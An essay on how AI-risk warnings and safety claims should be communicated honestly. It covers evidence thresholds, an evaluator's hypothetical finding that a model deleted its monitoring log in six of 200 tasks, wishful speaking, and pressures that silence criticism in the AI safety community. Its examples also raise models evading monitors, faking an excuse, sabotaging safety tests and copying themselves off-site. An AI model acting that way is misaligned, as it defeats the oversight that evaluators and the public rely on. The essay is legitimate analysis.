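The formula often puts the threshold too low, because it is right only if a warning is certain to prevent the harm. If the warning has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, a miss that is a million times as bad as a false alarm should count as only a thousand times as bad, and the threshold rises to about one in a thousand. False alarms may also do more harm as the stakes grow. Suppose each one carries a 1 percent chance of leading to an equally terrible disaster later, because people ignore a warning they should have heeded.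 A false alarm is then at least 1 percent as bad as a miss, so the threshold cannot fall below about 1 percent, however terrible the disaster. An advocate who leaves this out treats the harm from lost trust as fixed, as the argument for lying did.

### Claiming that a system is safe

The last column of the table comes from the same comparison. If wrongly declaring a model safe does harm *M* and wrongly withholding the declaration does harm *F*, declaring it safe is justified only when the probability that it is safe exceeds *M* / (*F* + *M*). Rudner's drug example follows the same rule. The evaluator thinks her model is 95 percent likely to be harmless. That would be enough to approve a batch of belt buckles, but if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, a public assurance of safety requires more than 99.9 percent.

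Even if the model had left the log alone in all 200 tasks, that might not be enough. A model that deletes the log in one of every hundred tasks, on average, would still have about a 13 percent chance of passing. To have a 95 percent chance of detecting something that happens once in a thousand tasks, the team would need to run about 3,000 tasks that resemble the model's real work. Douglas notes a similar weakness in the dioxin study, which had only 50 female rats at each dose and could not have detected a 1 percent rise in cancer.

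High stakes thus justify issuing a warning on weaker evidence, but they also mean that a claim of safety needs stronger evidence. An advocate who uses this argument to warn early can fairly hold AI companies to the stricter standard when they call a product safe. A company that wants proof of danger before delaying a release has to explain why it needs so much less proof that the release is safe.

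### What a listener learns from a warning

As the threshold for warning approaches zero, a bare warning conveys almost no information. Suppose a senator thinks that 1 percent of new models are dangerous. One evaluator warns about 80 percent of the dangerous models and 5 percent of the harmless ones. Her warning should raise the senator's estimate for that model from 1 percent to about 14 percent. A second evaluator, afraid of missing anything, warns about every dangerous model and 98 percent of the harmless ones. His warning should raise the estimate from 1 percent to only 1.02 percent.

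The senator may not know how readily each evaluator warns. If he assumes that the second warns as sparingly as the first, he will put the probability at 14 percent. The second evaluator will then have exaggerated the danger without saying anything false, and perhaps without meaning to.

He could avoid this by saying only what his threshold allows. "This deserves precautions" means that the danger is probable enough, given the costs, to act on. A 5 percent chance, or even a much smaller one, can justify that. "This is likely" is a claim about the probability alone, and "this has been shown" is a claim about the evidence. Neither becomes more accurate because the disaster would be worse. Isaac Levi, one of Rudner's early critics, distinguished between accepting a hypothesis as true and acting on it, as Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) recount in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* Much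 of the risk of exaggeration in AI warnings comes from treating a reason to act on a hypothesis as a reason to accept it as true.

The evaluator could tell the board that deliberate evasion is unlikely, about one chance in twenty, but serious enough to justify delaying the release while her team repeats the tests with more disk space. If she instead said that the model evades its monitors, she would be exaggerating, even though the probability is well above her threshold for warning.

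She also needs to name the precaution, because each one has its own threshold. Suppose a short delay does 1 unit of harm, abandoning the model does 100, and missing a real danger does 999. The delay is justified if the chance of danger is above 0.1 percent, but abandoning the model requires a chance above about 9 percent. At 5 percent, she should recommend the delay but not abandoning the model. An advocate who says only that "the stakes are too high to ignore this" has given no reason to choose one precaution over another.

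### Two roles for values

If values may affect how scientists judge evidence, scientists might believe whatever suits them. In a 2009 book that she summarises in *Values in Science*, Douglas addresses this worry by separating two roles for values. Values play a direct role when they are themselves the reason for a choice, as when a researcher refuses to run an experiment because it would make monkeys suffer. Douglas does not object to that. Values play an indirect role when scientists use them to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, given the harm a mistake would do. When scientists interpret evidence, she allows moral and political values only the indirect role, because otherwise the wish for a drug to be safe could count as a reason to think it is.

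By this standard, the evaluator may recommend a delay at 5 percent because a miss would be terrible. But wanting Congress to pass an AI safety bill doesn't justify counting the six deletions as evasions, because her wish has nothing to do with why the model deleted the log.

Outsiders cannot see which role the evaluator's values are playing, and she may not know herself. The philosopher Kevin Elliott has questioned whether the distinction between direct and indirect roles is clear. Douglas suggests checking how a scientist responds to new evidence. If the team repeats the 200 tasks with plenty of disk space and the model never touches the log, the evaluator's claims should change. If they don't, Douglas thinks either she cares about only one kind of mistake or her values are playing a direct role, and in both cases listeners have grounds to stop relying on her.

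Extreme stakes weaken this test. If the evaluator thinks a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, 200 clean runs cannot bring the probability below her threshold, and she can go on recommending precautions in good faith. But her estimate should still fall. If she said 5 percent before the clean runs and still says 5 percent afterwards, the stakes don't justify that. Listeners can check whether her estimate fell only if she gave a number or a range before the runs.

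Caution can also compound when several people handle the same evidence. Suppose the person who labels the transcripts counts every doubtful deletion as an evasion, because missing a real one would be so serious. If the evaluator then applies a low threshold for the same reason, the seriousness of a miss is counted twice. If the labeller, the evaluator and the company's head of policy each quietly double the estimate to be safe, a 5 percent estimate reaches the public as 40 percent. Each might defend their own step as reasonable caution, and nobody would have decided to exaggerate.

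### Reporting only probabilities

In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a way for scientists to avoid these judgements. He thought they should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decisions to others. The evaluator would tell the board only "5 percent". If the board members disagreed about how bad a miss would be, they could each apply their own threshold.

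Rudner had already considered this answer. He argued that stating the probability is 5 percent means accepting the hypothesis that it is 5 percent, and the scientist still has to decide whether the evidence for that is good enough. Douglas makes the same point with medical studies that rely on death certificates. Doctors sometimes record the wrong cause of death, and for rare cancers nobody knows how often, so researchers who try to account for this error have to decide when their estimate of it is good enough. The evaluator's 5 percent depends partly on how her team reads the six transcripts. She might have said 1 percent if they had treated every deletion as housekeeping, or 20 percent if they had treated every one as evasion.

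Philosophers still disagree about whether this reply succeeds. Henschen (2021) argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Douglas and others have failed to refute Jeffrey. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of how they have to present their results. For example, if the company's release procedure offers only "pass", "fail" and "investigate", the evaluator has to turn her 5 percent into one of those words, and the choice depends on which mistake she would rather make.

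The reply shows at most that values are hard to remove completely. That matters less for honest communication than for the philosophy of science. If the evaluator says "probably about 5 percent, but anywhere from 1 to 20 depending on how you read six transcripts", her values may have influenced the range. The board still learns far more than it would from a warning alone, and it can judge for itself how bad each kind of error would be.

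Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal in 2013 by arguing that scientists can hedge their findings, such as by stating how uncertain they are or what the findings depend on. The climate panel's graded vocabulary of uncertainty is a well-known example. The evaluator could report that the model deleted its log in six of 200 tasks, that the disk was nearly full each time, and that the reason is unclear from the transcripts. No reasonable person would dispute any of this, whatever they thought of AI. But the board must decide whether to release the model, and a report that lists only undisputed facts gives it little help.

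In 2019 Brian MacGillivray argued that risk assessors should keep to the value-free ideal and handle uncertainty formally, by using several models, testing how much the answer changes when the assumptions change, and feeding the results into a decision analysis with explicit values. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply that someone still has to choose which models to include and how many. They also point out that he wants predictions to be both reliable and informative, although analysts can usually make a prediction more reliable only by making it vaguer.

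Following MacGillivray's approach, the evaluator would calculate the probability of evasion for each reading of the six transcripts and show the board all the results. This would be better than giving a single number, but she would still have to decide whether to include a far-fetched reading in which the model filled the disk itself to create an excuse. She might miss a real evasion if she left it out, or alarm the board over very little if she included it. Hicks and colleagues also caution against treating such choices as a simple comparison of two harms, and their caution applies to the formula above. Putting deaths, lost income and damage to ecosystems on one scale requires a debatable judgement, as does choosing a value for *M*.

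### Audiences with different values

MacGillivray also asked what authority scientists have to decide which mistakes are worse for everyone else. Hicks and colleagues answer that scientists can take the values for that judgement from elected officials, an agency's legal mandate or discussions with the people a decision will affect, instead of using their own. A legislature could, for instance, tell evaluators how to weigh a missed sabotage attempt against a needless delay. Until one does, evaluators at AI companies, who are not elected, have to rely on their own judgement or their employer's.

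Uygun Tunç and Tunç argue that disagreements about evidence tend to fade as evidence accumulates, but disagreements about social values may never be resolved. Scientists who let such values decide how much evidence they require therefore make agreement harder to reach. Two evaluators who both put the risk at 5 percent could publish opposite conclusions about whether a model is dangerous because they weigh false alarms and missed dangers differently, and more tests might never bring them to agree.

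In *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* (2015), which uses research on neonicotinoid insecticides as its main case, the philosopher Stephen John argues that the argument from inductive risk does not apply to public communication. An adviser who knows her client can adjust her threshold for evidence to what the client stands to lose, but a public statement reaches people who want different things. The evaluator's announcement might reach a senator who fears extinction, an investor, and a hospital that has been waiting for the model to help read scans. If she lowers her threshold to suit the senator, the hospital may act on a claim that it would have rejected if it had seen the evidence. John calls this mismatch "epistemic risk misalignment" in *Epistemic risk paternalism* (2019).

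He wants scientists to keep to fixed standards in public, so that listeners know what "we have found" means without knowing the speaker's politics. The evaluator could tell her board in private that the result worries her, but she could tell the public only what meets her field's usual standard of evidence. She could publish the six deletions but not announce that the model evades monitoring.

This would prevent a good deal of exaggeration, but it has two weaknesses when applied to AI. A high fixed standard reduces the chance that the public will hear a false alarm but raises the chance that it will hear nothing about a real danger, even if nobody intended that trade-off. It also needs a standard that people already share. Toxicologists have conventions about sample sizes and significance levels, while researchers who test models for deception have far fewer conventions, though some have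 proposed an epistemic code for the field. An evaluator can still tell the public about a danger when the evidence falls short of the standard, if she presents her advice as advice. She can say that her team has not established that the model evades monitoring, but that in her judgement the company should wait.

### Sincerity and wishful speaking

John goes further in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), denying that scientists have any basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Carrie Figdor summarises and criticises his reasoning in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* (2023). John argues that people learn from a scientific body because they assume that it makes only claims that meet scientific standards, and that such claims deserve acceptance. On his account, a spokesman's private beliefs play no part in this,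 so a spokesman who disagrees with a panel's consensus can properly announce it.

In *Scientific deceit*, John (2018) imagines a climate scientist who sincerely believes that climate change is worse than feared, though other scientists have not yet reviewed the evidence. If the field's standards require such review, she acts wrongly by making the claim as a scientist, even if it is probably true. Similarly, an evaluator who is privately certain that her model is evading its monitors should not present that certainty as a finding.

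John's case against transparency and honesty is more troubling. He argues that many people have a naive picture of science, so openness about how scientists really work can destroy justified trust. Admitting uncertainty can also lead the public to ignore a sound conclusion. John accepts honesty as a default, but thinks a spuriously precise claim may sometimes lead people to a true belief when a hedged one would not. On this view, the evaluator might be justified in saying "5 percent" as though it were a measurement if her board ignores ranges.

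Alfred Moore (2018), in a reply to John, recalls a 1961 survey suggesting that 90 percent of doctors would choose not to tell patients about a cancer diagnosis. Some said they feared that patients would kill themselves, though they had no good evidence for this. Moore's comparison shows how easily experts can misjudge what the public can bear to hear. Joshua Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, reads John as permitting experts to lie to protect public trust, and rejects that view. Figdor objects that John takes the public's deference to science for granted, when scientific bodies compete with companies, campaign groups and the media to be believed. AI safety institutes face the same competition, so one that released a falsely precise figure would give its critics a reason to prefer a figure from another source.

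Instead of requiring sincerity, John proposes that scientists avoid "wishful speaking". A scientist speaks wishfully when she makes a claim that falls short of the relevant standards of evidence, and makes it because of the good that will follow if people believe it, whether or not it is true. His example is an epidemiologist who says a vaccine is safe, knowing she lacks the evidence, because she expects that even an unsafe vaccine would do more good than harm. The evaluator would be doing the same if, to help a safety bill pass, she announced that her tests had shown deliberate evasion. This would be wishful speaking even if she believed the claim and the model later turned out to be evading its monitors.

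The norm fits the suspicion about AI advocates well, because it condemns exaggeration for a good cause without requiring anyone to prove a lie. It works less well for forecasts of human extinction, because there is no scientific standard for establishing them. If experts could say in public only what their field had established, they could say almost nothing about the probability that AI will kill everyone, and people reasonably want to know what they think. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was giving a personal estimate when he put that probability above 10 percent, and a personal estimate should be judged first by whether the speaker believes it. If he had written that research had established the figure, his sincere belief in it would not have justified the claim.

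## Why criticism inside the community may go unsaid

A norm against wishful speaking doesn't cover silence. If a researcher finds a flaw in a colleague's experiment on deceptive AI but keeps quiet because a safety bill relies on the result, she makes no claim that anyone could check against the evidence. But researchers may also keep quiet about such flaws for many reasons other than the stakes.

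Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a colleague's test of an AI model, and she lives on a one-year grant from a foundation he advises. She may doubt herself, since he is better known and has studied the subject for ten years. If she trusts her own reading, she may ask a mentor, who warns her that the foundation will be annoyed. She may worry that opponents of an AI safety bill will quote her. Explaining the flaw might mean publishing a method for making a model hide its goals. If she used to work for the company whose model he tested, she may have signed a promise not to criticise it. Any one of these reasons could keep her from making the flaw public, and outsiders could not tell which one did.

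| Reason for silence | Would it exist if little were at stake? | What high stakes add |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing a grant or job | Yes, in any field with few funders | Exclusion hurts more if no other work seems as important |
| Deference to senior figures | Yes, in every field | People may rely more on others when a hard question matters |
| Confidentiality and non-disparagement terms | Yes, in any competitive industry | Very little |
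| Fear of helping opponents | Yes, in any political movement | Losing a vote might cost lives |
| Information hazards | Only if the information could do harm | The whole reason depends on them |

Public criticism helps everyone who might have relied on a bad result, but the critic alone bears the risk. Suppose a criticism would save other researchers $1 million of wasted work but has a 10 percent chance of losing the critic an $80,000 grant. The field benefits, while the critic's expected loss is $8,000. This problem exists in any field, but high stakes can give the critic more to lose. Early in 2023, a software engineer who had left industry to work for the community wrote that angering every funder would hurt because it would end the engineer's chance to help with what seemed most important. The engineer did not expect to end up in poverty, because there were other software jobs.

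Fear of helping opponents is the motive that best fits the suspicion that extreme stakes corrupt honest communication, but few people have admitted to it. Members of the community who explain why they or others kept quiet mostly mention money and careers.

### The reception of *Democratising Risk*

The fullest account of such pressure comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and supplies much of AI safety's money and staff. In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk released the paper *Democratising Risk*. They argued that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe method, objected to its reliance on what they called a techno-utopian approach, and called for more democracy in decisions about such risks.

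In a post accompanying the paper, Cremer and Kemp called it the most emotionally draining paper they had written. It went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and they had sought out about half of the reviewers as likely sceptics. They said they had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors over disputes about whether to publish. Some reviewers told them that the community already welcomed criticism, then tried to stop the paper from being published. Cremer and Kemp wrote that these reviewers acted largely out of fear of offending funders. Senior scholars told them in private that anyone who criticised the movement's central figures might be unable to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Others accused them of poor scholarship or bad intentions. Some readers said they agreed with the paper but asked Cremer and Kemp not to repeat their names.

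Cremer and Kemp added that they did not know whether the fear about funding was warranted. They mentioned the stakes only as a reason to speak up, because a wrong approach to existential risk could end very badly.

William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied that it pained him to hear what Cremer and Kemp had been through. He offered to fund in-depth critical work on effective altruism or longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, and invited suggestions. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who was about to join Open Philanthropy, was angry that reviewers had accused the two scholars of bad intentions but thought the scholars' fears about funding were unfounded. Open Philanthropy had regularly given grants to Cremer's institute, and the former employee found it inconceivable that one paper would end them. Kemp's centre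 did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so it had no grant to lose. The former employee had searched at length for a clear case of a funder punishing criticism and had not found one.

One of the two authors largely agreed, because the senior scholars had offered no convincing evidence of the threat and the author's own dealings with Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite. But some people with influence over junior researchers' funding and posts had believed the threat was real and acted on it. So people further down can discourage criticism on a funder's behalf even when the funder behaves well. MacAskill's offer could not do much about that, because a junior researcher is more likely to act on a supervisor's private advice than on a founder's public promise.

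It is uncertain how much pressure there was. The authors protected their reviewers' names, so outsiders cannot check the account, and a later critic said there was no evidence that the paper was received as they described. A mentor who thinks a paper is weak may also find it easier to blame the funders than to say so. If the account is accurate, it is good evidence of pressure to stay silent, but that pressure came from fear about funding, which might arise in any field with one dominant donor.

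### Evidence that silence leaves behind

In January 2023 about ten anonymous members of the effective altruism movement, most of whom worked on existential risk, published *Doing EA Better*, a critique of more than 20,000 words. They had written most of it before the November 2022 collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors. They stayed anonymous because they thought they could lose jobs, access to events and future grants if they spoke openly.

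They distinguished shallow criticism, which uses the movement's own vocabulary to propose small technical changes, from deep criticism, which implies that something fundamental is wrong or targets a prominent person. They thought the movement was very open to shallow criticism and remarkably resistant to deep criticism.

Their most telling example concerned Bankman-Fried. In a 2022 contest for criticism of the movement, one entrant used a pseudonym to warn about the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires, and won nothing. A related comment contained what the authors considered well-supported reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, but other readers voted it down heavily and the commenter eventually deleted it. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023. The readers may have just disagreed with the comment, but the movement lost a useful warning without any funder having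 to intervene.

A critic who had worked for one of the movement's main organisations replied that *Doing EA Better* gave only two examples of people who had to hide their names, and one was its own authors. Choosing to be anonymous does not prove that anonymity was necessary. The critic also named people whom the movement had rewarded for disagreeing with it, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was very young when he criticised its views on economic growth. The authors answered that fear stops people from publishing, so examples are bound to be few.

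The number of published criticisms cannot show whether fear keeps people quiet, because it would be low if fear were widespread and also if people had little to criticise. The experiences of people who do speak are better evidence. One person who had published a critique of longtermism thought fears of speaking out were irrational until a central organisation rejected their job application, explaining that the applicant was not convinced of longtermism. The applicant had no complaint about how the organisation behaved, and an employer can reasonably prefer people who share its aims. But if most employers in a small field have the same preference, people who disagree will have fewer job options even when nobody means to punish them.

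A survey would be better evidence, but none seems to have asked AI safety researchers whether they have withheld criticism and why. Frightened people might not answer truthfully, a problem social scientists address with a list experiment. Half the respondents, chosen at random, would see four harmless statements, such as "I have moved house since 2024", and report only how many are true of them. The other half would see the same four plus "I have withheld a criticism for fear of losing funding". If the first group averaged 1.6 and the second 1.9, about 30 percent of respondents would have withheld criticism for that reason, and nobody would have revealed their own answer. A third group could see a version of the fifth statement that ends "for fear of harming AI safety", which would help to separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of money.

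### Hard questions with high stakes

A doubter may also decide that everyone else must be right, and so have no criticism left to withhold. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, many people gave obviously wrong answers about the lengths of lines after the rest of a group had done so. One might expect people to resist the group more when accuracy matters.

Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, found that this depends on how hard the question is. Students saw a picture of a "perpetrator" and then had to pick the same person out of a line-up. Each student sat with two confederates of the experimenters, who sometimes gave the same wrong answer. Students had several seconds to look at the pictures in the easy version, but saw the perpetrator for only half a second in the hard version. The experimenters told some students that this was a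 pilot study, and others that police and courts would use the test and that the most accurate participants would win money. The percentages show how often students gave the confederates' wrong answer.

| | Accuracy seemed unimportant | Accuracy seemed important |
|---|---|---|
| Easy identification | 33% | 16% |
| Hard identification | 35% | 51% |

Higher stakes made students more independent when they could see the answer for themselves, but made them conform more when they could not, presumably because they wanted to be right and the others seemed to know. A second study again found more conformity on the hard task when accuracy mattered.

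The question of whether an advanced AI would escape human control resembles the hard task. Nobody can look up the answer, and a mistake could be terrible, so a conscientious newcomer has good reason to rely on people who have thought about it for longer. But outsiders may then mistake copied opinions for independent ones. Suppose eleven researchers each have a 60 percent chance of judging a yes-or-no question correctly, and both answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If all eleven agree after thinking separately, the chance that they are right is about 99 percent, but if ten copied the eleventh, it is still 60 percent.

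The experiment is only indirect evidence about AI safety. The students were among strangers and had a small prize as an incentive to identify a face accurately, whereas a researcher on a grant may have an incentive to please. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* includes a 2019 study in which 76 political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina conformed more to a majority from their own group than to one from outside it. AI safety is a closely connected community, and the people who disagree with a newcomer are often colleagues and friends. Deference could lead people to be too alarmed or not alarmed enough, depending on what the senior figures believe.

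### Secrets and contracts

An information hazard is true information whose spread could cause harm, such as instructions for making a dangerous virus. Avoiding such hazards is the reason for silence that depends most directly on the stakes, and it is sometimes a good reason. A researcher who finds a simple way to make a model sabotage its own safety tests should probably tell the developer before making it public. But when someone wrongly labels information a hazard, the mistake is hard to correct, because showing that the information is harmless requires describing it. Cremer urged effective altruists to stop classifying everything as an information hazard.

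A recent case shows how safety and commercial motives can overlap. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on private data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Someone who fears a race towards uncontrollable AI has reason to hide such information, and so does any company with competitors. Readers cannot tell how much each motive counted, but they know that something is missing because METR had the right to disclose the redactions and describe which findings depended on them.

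Some former employees may stay silent because they signed a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids them to criticise a company, usually in return for money. Before 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements that also forbade them to reveal that the agreements existed, so the public could not tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or had signed. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign helped expose the practice, and OpenAI then said it would not enforce the terms. Critics have reported that Anthropic also put non-disparagement clauses into some severance agreements and dropped them only after the outcry over OpenAI's. An Anthropic co-founder described the wording as unclear, but former employees have said it was explicit.

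Companies in many industries use such terms to protect their reputations, so their use isn't evidence that fear of catastrophe corrupts anyone. But because of these terms, a lack of complaints from former staff before 2024 is weak evidence that staff were satisfied.

### Judgement inside AI companies

Some insiders describe a subtler problem, in which belief in their employer's mission changes what people are willing to question. Zarkesh (2026) writes *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* as an early Anthropic employee who led a research infrastructure team and resigned about three months earlier. Zarkesh still thinks the company selects for altruistic people. But if those people believe Anthropic will do more good than its competitors, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromising on safety principles easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong a case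 the company needed before it would risk falling behind.

This is one of the few accounts in which someone names the stakes themselves as the cause. However, Zarkesh is interpreting colleagues' motives and did not work on safety research. The letter also does not show that people hid criticisms they had formed, since they may sincerely have judged each compromise to be right.

A safety researcher with experience inside an AI company has described similar pressures on that research, calling its standards of judgement "extremely distorted". The researcher mentioned incentives to do work that helps the product and to avoid thinking too hard about how a method that works now might eventually fail. The researcher also said that staff come to see their company's success as good in itself, and considered this fault especially bad at Anthropic. Staff also overrate their inside knowledge, according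 to the researcher, who cited as evidence that typical employees often underestimate both how fast AI will improve and how alarmingly it will misbehave.

Others pointed out that many people outside the companies have underestimated AI progress too. Company staff could say that the forum writers who criticise them have their own distortions, and the researcher agreed that they do, in roughly the opposite direction. Employees and outside researchers with similar expertise could help settle this by writing down predictions about the next generation of models, so that anyone could later check which group had erred and in which direction.

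### Companies, funders and shared beliefs

The community also produces a great deal of harsh public criticism, much of it aimed at Anthropic, the AI company with the closest ties to the community. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, one of a long series of detailed posts, calls Anthropic "a frustrating company" and its safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. He also doubts that an AI bill Anthropic drafted would be better than no bill, because it would override so many state laws. When Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, people who still worked at Anthropic supported him. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, presents that support as what was new, since others had left AI companies with similar warnings before.

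Evaluators have been willing to criticise Anthropic too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low. But they thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In November, METR again agreed that the risk had been low, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

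On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI that it describes as dangerous, while weakening its safety pledges and using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the Center for AI Safety led the effort and that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) quotes the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, who expressed a worry close to Zarkesh's when he warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

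All this makes it implausible that fear of harming the cause generally silences criticism of AI companies. For many of these critics, high stakes are the reason to speak. But the best-known signatories, including Steven Pinker, Laurence Tribe and Judea Pearl, have secure reputations outside AI safety. A junior researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic has much more to lose and is more likely to be afraid.

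The statement is also a poor test of whether people can question the community's shared beliefs, because people can sign it whether or not they think AI is likely to kill everyone. Gary Marcus, who objects to talk of extinction, signed it, and so did Nate Soares, who argues that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. A better test is what happens to insiders who argue that the danger is small or that the field has the wrong priorities. Thorstad wrote some of his objections to the mathematics of existential risk while at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which depended heavily on the movement's donors. His case is evidence against the claim that the community simply suppresses such criticism. But the job applicant's rejection suggests that such disagreement can still hurt someone's chances of being hired.

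Criticism of funders is also public, but much of it comes from people with little left to lose. One prominent critic, whose organisation no longer received grants from Open Philanthropy, argued that the foundation had stopped supporting most of the people who shaped the field. The critic believed that its grantees had to avoid saying anything strange or embarrassing. The critic also thought that attacking OpenAI had become safe after the foundation's relations with that company broke down, but that attacking Anthropic was still slightly risky unless one mixed in some praise. The critic was inferring these unwritten rules from who received money. Another participant offered a more mundane explanation, that the foundation had only two specialists in technical AI safety and did not fund much of it.

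The evidence, which is mostly individual stories, suggests that companies are easier to criticise than funders or shared beliefs. But the line between company and funder is becoming less clear. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, was an early investor in Anthropic. When Joe Carlsmith left the foundation for Anthropic, he showed his announcement to both communications teams before publishing it, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025). Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and the company's public offering valued it at $1.5 trillion. If much of that money goes to the nonprofits that assess AI companies, the nonprofits' staff may become as cautious about Anthropic as Cremer and Kemp's reviewers were about Open Philanthropy.

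## Why people tolerate exaggeration for a cause they believe in

Experiments on political speech suggest that listeners who share a speaker's cause will often excuse even a statement they know to be false. Some exaggerated warnings begin with a lie, but many come from people who believe what they say. When researchers keep quiet about a flawed result, the public may keep hearing a warning that the evidence doesn't support.

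### Four routes to an exaggerated warning

Suppose ten researchers separately estimate the chance that a new AI model would copy itself to an outside computer without permission. The evidence supports about 10 percent, but newspapers report a much higher figure. This could happen through deliberate overstatement, self-deception, uneven checking or selection.

A researcher who believes a risk is 10 percent but says it is 30 percent is deliberately overstating it. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* calls a lie supposedly told for a greater good a "noble lie". Most people dislike lying, but *Motivated Interpretations of Deceptive Information* describes evidence that they lie more when they can justify it to themselves. In one experiment, participants earned more money for reporting a higher die roll. Some rolled once, while others rolled three times but had to report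 only the first roll. Those who rolled three times lied more, and seem to have reported the highest number they saw. The highest of three rolls averages almost 5, compared with 3.5 for a single roll. Similarly, a researcher who analyses her data in three ways and publishes only the most alarming result can tell herself that she did find it.

She may also come to believe the 30 percent. Von Hippel and Trivers, like Yudkowsky, trace self-deception to evolution. They argue that it helps people deceive others, because those who believe their own falsehoods give off fewer signs of lying, use less mental effort and may face milder punishment if caught. In *Why moral advocacy leads to polarization and proselytization*, Abeywickrama, Rhee and colleagues report three studies of how advocacy affects the advocate, with 255, 218 and 115 participants. They attribute part of the effect to people persuading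 themselves.

Uneven checking can exaggerate a danger even if nobody wants to mislead anyone. Suppose 20 of a team's test results contain a bug. Ten make the model look more dangerous than it is, and ten make it look safer. The team expects danger, so it examines reassuring results closely and finds eight of the ten bugs in them. It checks alarming results less closely because they look right, and finds only two of the ten bugs there. Of the ten bugs that remain, eight exaggerate the danger. A company team eager to release the model might make the opposite mistake. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, a review of research on strongly held moral beliefs, reports that people become less willing to look for corrective information once they see an issue in highly moral terms.

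Selective reporting can mislead even when no researcher has made a mistake. Suppose ten researchers honestly estimate the chance of AI escape at 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14 and 19 percent. The average is 10, but the headline reads "Researcher sees 19 percent chance of AI escape". If such estimates follow a bell curve around 10 percent with a standard deviation of 4 points, the highest of ten will average about 16 percent and the highest of a hundred about 20. Headlines would therefore become more alarming as the field grew, even without new evidence. With a standard deviation of only 1 point, the highest of ten would average about 11.5 percent, so selective reporting distorts the evidence most when experts disagree widely, as they do about extinction. A company that quotes only the 4 percent estimate distorts the evidence in the other direction.

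A rule against lying would stop only the deliberate overstatement. Publishing all ten estimates would correct the headline, but it wouldn't help if most of the researchers had convinced themselves of a higher number or checked their results unevenly.

### Excusing a falsehood that serves the cause

Mueller and Skitka (2017), in *Liars, Damned Liars, and Zealots*, studied how people judge someone who lies for a cause they share. Participants in a 2014 survey read a monologue about federal funding for Planned Parenthood, a US provider of reproductive health care, which they believed public radio had broadcast. The researchers told a randomly chosen group that the monologue was true and the rest that it was false. Participants then rated how justified the speaker was, and reported their own position on the issue and how strongly they saw it as a moral one.

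*Study examines tolerance of political lies for shared views*, a summary from the researchers' university, UIC, reports that all the respondents valued honesty but were more accepting of a lie that served a moral goal they shared. They also condemned advocacy for the opposing side more harshly, whether or not it was true. Mueller and Skitka add that this tolerance has limits, since earlier work found that people do not excuse terrible crimes committed for a moral end.

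The experimenters could randomly assign the label "true" or "false", but not people's convictions. People with strong convictions may differ from others in many ways, and some may not have believed the label. Galak and Critcher addressed the second problem in *Who Sees Which Political Falsehoods as More Acceptable and Why*. In five studies, they showed Americans politicians' statements that a fact-checker had marked as false, and asked whether participants thought the statement was really false and whether the politician had known that. After they accounted for those answers, Democrats and Republicans still found their own party's falsehoods more acceptable.

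The leniency was greatest for falsehoods that advanced the party's stated policies, and weaker for falsehoods about a politician's own past or meant to stop eligible people from voting. Galak and Critcher think a policy falsehood can reassure supporters that the politician is loyal to their aims. If AI safety researchers react similarly, they would more readily forgive a colleague who overstated a test result to help a safety bill than one who invented a qualification.

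People may also excuse a false statement because its general message, or gist, seems true. *The Moral Psychology of Misinformation* (Effron and Helgason, 2022) reviews experiments on this, some of them Effron's own. It discusses the false claim that guns kill 500 Americans a day, about four times the real number. Imagining that guns might someday kill that many makes the broader message that guns kill many Americans seem truer, so the false figure seems less unethical, even though people don't come to believe it.

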